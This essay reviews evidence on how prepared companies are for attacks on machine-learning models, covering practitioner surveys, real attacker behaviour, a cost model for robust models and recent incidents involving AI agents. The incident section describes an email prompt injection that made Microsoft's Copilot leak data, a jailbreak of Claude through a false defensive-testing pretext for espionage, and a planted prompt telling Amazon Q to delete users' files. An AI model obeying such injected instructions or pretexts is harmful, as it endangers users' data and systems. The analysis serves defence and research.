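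All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and malware, the organisation's main threats.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, perhaps because they remembered Tay, and six chose model theft. Only two chose adversarial examples, on which researchers had by then written more than 1,000 papers. The answers add up to 29, one more than the 28 organisations, so the table contains a small error.

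Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow protected models against attack, because large companies publish these libraries. But even if a library has no bugs, the models that people train with it can still be easy to fool.

The sample left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also overrepresented fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, which have strong reasons to care about security, so the average company in 2020 was probably even less prepared.

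Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, tried to find out why so few companies had defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruiting mainly through the freelancing site Upwork. Their advertisement did not mention security, since that would have attracted people who already cared about it. Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

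Most had never had a reason to learn about attacks on models. Their security training at work covered passwords and phishing emails, and their clients did not ask for protected models. Three had come across the subject in university courses, but none could describe a defence in detail.

Others knew of the attacks but misunderstood them. One participant, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to get deep inside the company's servers to use an adversarial example. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that sending queries can be enough.

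Even well-informed engineers faced obstacles. Often nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models, and security staff worked separately from the people who built them. Deadlines left little time. One participant said a bank would not accept a less accurate model, because the bank would lose money. Another, who worked for a defence contractor, thought a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year.

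"Nearly half" is a poor estimate for practitioners in general, because Mink and colleagues were looking for reasons rather than frequencies, and freelancers may know less about a company's defences than its permanent staff. The reasons are more useful because they distinguish companies that had weighed the risk and accepted it from companies where nobody had considered it. Most participants seem to have worked for companies where nobody had considered it.

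### Newer surveys

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (February 2026) has too few participants to support the comparison in its title. It surveyed 12 professionals online for ten minutes each, some of whom had responded to a poster at a 2023 conference. The academic participants were 15 students, not researchers, who tried to poison a bakery chatbot's training data as an exercise.

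Five of the 12 professionals had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects. Concern about attacks was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. This link fits the interviews by Mink and colleagues, but the evidence for it is weak. The study ran six statistical tests, which would give about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent (1 − 0.95⁶). A common correction for this requires a p-value below about 0.008 (0.05 ÷ 6), and neither of the two results for a security background meets it, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035.

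The World Economic Forum ran much larger surveys for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) and the next edition. For the 2025 edition, it surveyed 321 executives and other specialists in September and October 2024. Of these, 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than any other technology over the following year, but only 37% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them.

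The 66% chose an answer that covered criminals' use of AI and the use of AI to detect intrusions as well as attacks on models, so the figure does not measure fear of attacks on models specifically. The two numbers therefore don't prove that companies are ignoring a danger they recognise, although people often quote them together as proof.

A year later, the share with an assessment process had risen 27 percentage points to 64%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). The survey had 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, so chance alone cannot explain a rise this large, though a different mix of organisations might explain part of it.

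The 64% also combines the 40% of organisations that review AI tools periodically with the 24% that check them only once, before deployment. If everyone in the second group would have answered "no" to the yes-or-no question in 2024, the comparable rise would be only from 37% to 40%. That is unlikely, because a single check is still a process, but it shows how much the result could depend on the question's wording.

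Neither survey describes what an assessment involves. A company could answer "yes" after asking its supplier where it stores data, without testing whether an email can take control of its assistant. Data leaks were the most common main concern about generative AI in the 2026 survey (34%), ahead of attackers' growing capabilities (29%). Prompt injection can cause a leak, but so can an employee who pastes a confidential document into a chatbot.

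### How attackers behaved before language-model agents

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies gave attacks on their models a low priority partly because criminals seldom used the methods that academics study. It supports this with three case studies and a review of published research. Four of its six authors worked at Meta, Norton or Robust Intelligence, which gave them access to systems that outsiders rarely see.

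The first case is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The system looks for signs that a program is acting instead of a person, then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether it behaves like a spammer's, for example by posting unusually fast. The last layer examines the content, using the kind of neural network that researchers typically attack.

A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer stopped it. If she sends thousands of test posts to find out, the first layer is likely to block her. This would make it hard to carry out Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, which typically needed at least 9,000 test messages.

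The second case concerns a security company's detector for phishing pages, which compares screenshots with the appearance of genuine sites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Apruzzese and colleagues had to look through 4,600 of them to find 100 that somebody might have altered to evade detection. The tricks were simple, such as changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

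None of this required attackers to compute a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can prove from a picture how an attacker made it. The sample is also limited to pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

Blurring a logo to fool a classifier is still an attack on the model, and some of these pages would fit a broad definition of an adversarial example. The case is good evidence that attackers avoid complicated mathematics, but not that they avoid attacking models.

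In the third case, a contest in 2021, competitors had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners, a team of two, sent the detectors 320 queries and the fourth-placed team sent 9,982, so the winners' attack was far more efficient by the usual academic measure. But the winners did not finish until day 42, while the third-placed competitor, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries. A criminal in a hurry would probably prefer the third-placed method, although 42 days overstates the winners' work because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

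Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Sixty-four were mainly about attacks and 24 were mainly about defences. This ratio of 2.7 to 1 is higher than the 2.1 to 1 that Zhang later found for security venues.

| Feature of the 88 papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
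| Ran tests on images | 63% |
| Ran tests on malware, phishing or network intrusions | 5% |
| Tested a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Did not mention economic costs at all | 27% |

The gap between 63% and 5% is striking for computer security conferences, because malware and phishing detectors face attackers every day. Images are convenient to study because anyone can download a standard collection and compare results, whereas companies rarely share their detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore ask companies to give researchers more access, and ask researchers to estimate how much time and skill, as well as how many queries, a criminal would need for an attack.

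Predictions from outside academia were no better. In 2020 the market research firm Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022 and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", out of more than 1,600 reports. The database misses attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but these results don't support a figure anywhere near 30%.

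### When a robust model is worth its cost

If attacks are rare, a company may be right not to defend its model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this argument with a simple calculation. Suppose every mistake costs the company the same amount, whether or not an attacker caused it, and every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. A robust model is then worth using only if

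p × A > z

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy the company gives up by switching to the robust model. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate.

Image classifiers fall well short of that. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models are on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best undefended model. By this formula, switching would make sense only if more than about 5.9% of all inputs were attacks. The true threshold would be higher, because the formula assumes that a robust model is as accurate on attacked pictures as on ordinary ones. Even the best robust model gets more than a quarter of attacked pictures wrong. Raff and colleagues add that training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times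 as much computation.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the answer changes if a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a criminal may move the money abroad. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold in the same calculation is about one input in 1,600. The researchers therefore recommend robust models for some governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others.

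They advise most other companies to change the system around the model. A company can require customers to register before they query the model, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of its decisions by hand. It can also attach a cryptographic signature to each training example, which reveals later changes but does not help if the example was already poisoned when it arrived.

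One of Raff and colleagues' eight case studies involves a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to verify people's identities. Criminals got past it with stolen photographs and deepfake videos, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key, which would have made the fraud much harder regardless of how well the face recognition worked.

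The argument is convincing for classifiers in ordinary businesses, but its estimates of risk are largely the authors' own judgements. For example, they rate poisoning as unrealistic after excluding manual attacks, such as the one on Tay. Mink and colleagues mention another real case of attackers poisoning the malware detection service VirusTotal so that it labelled harmless files as malicious.

Raff and colleagues also consider model theft unattractive, because a thief could build a model instead and would always be behind the original. This argument is less persuasive for language models that are very expensive to train. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, but it did not publish that evidence.

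None of the eight cases involves an agent built on a language model. The calculation is hard to apply to prompt injection, because a company cannot simply pay for a language model that reliably resists it. The advice to change the surrounding system applies much better.

### Attacks on language models and agents since 2025

Public reports since 2025 include attacks that manipulated a model and attacks that used ordinary weaknesses in the software around one.

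| Case | How the attackers or testers got in | Did they manipulate a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Instructions in an email | Yes, in a researchers' test |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A badly configured access token | They tried to |
| Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | No |
| Espionage using Claude, September 2025 | A false story about the purpose of the work | Yes |
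| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Third-party software | No |

The Copilot case is the clearest example of prompt injection. The company Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft's assistant send a company's private data to an outsider, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The case shows that the attack could work on a widely used product, but not that criminals were using it.

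*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used the company's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a few of them. The group jailbroke Claude without using gradients, by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a security company and splitting the work into steps that looked harmless.

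An attempted attack on Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers, shows how the two kinds of weakness can combine. According to Amazon, an outsider used a badly configured token to add a prompt to the product's code. The prompt told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon sent it to customers in an update, but it did not run because the added code contained a mistake. Better control of the token would have stopped the attack, but once the prompt was in the code, the attack depended on the assistant obeying it.

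The attack on Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, did far more damage, though the attackers didn't manipulate any model. Google's security researchers reported that they used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. The same theft could have happened to a product without AI.

The intrusion at Anthropic was also an attack on a company's systems rather than on a model, although the attackers used AI and Anthropic's product is AI. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that researchers at the start-up Cathedral said their AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source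 code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Five cases are too few to show which kind of attack is more common. Companies also choose what to disclose, and they may detect a stolen token more easily than a prompt that made an assistant misbehave once. The cases do support Apruzzese and colleagues' point that attackers use simple methods. They give less support to the idea that defending against attacks on models can be put off. An attacker can now try to mislead an agent by sending it an email, whereas fooling a classifier in 2022 took some skill or a lot of patience.

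### Slow companies or misdirected research

Companies are only partly to blame for the gap. Mink and colleagues often found that the people in charge of a model had never thought about attacks or had misunderstood them, and in those cases the company is mainly at fault. Some suppliers of AI products also gave outsiders no way to report flaws.

In 2019 researchers got malicious files past the antivirus company Cylance's detector by adding text from a harmless program that the detector classified as safe. Raff and colleagues point out that this repeats the trick of adding innocent words to spam, which Dalvi and colleagues had analysed 15 years earlier. That research was freely available, but Cylance's detector was still vulnerable to the attack.

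Other companies had considered the risk and given it low priority. In 2022 the head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why the company should prioritize adversarial examples when attackers already had many more common ways to evade detection. Facebook had reason to invest in detecting fake accounts before defending against small changes to images. In these cases the research deserves more criticism than the companies, because it tested images far more often than malware or phishing and usually ignored the rest of the system.

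Research on attacks that nobody is using can still be useful. Criminals choose whatever is easy, and a method that needs an expert today may later come in a free program. Raff and colleagues also defend this work as basic science because it reveals what models have learned. But neither reason justifies putting so much of the effort into the same few threat models.

Prompt injection is different, because researchers study it intensively and many companies know about it. The World Economic Forum warns executives in its 2026 report that prompt injections can manipulate AI agents. The main obstacle is the lack of a dependable defence. Several engineers interviewed by Mink and colleagues said they would look for a ready-made package to protect their models, as they would for other software, but no package yet reliably withstands a skilled attacker using prompt injection.

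That excuses companies for using models that an attacker can fool, but not for giving those models unlimited access.
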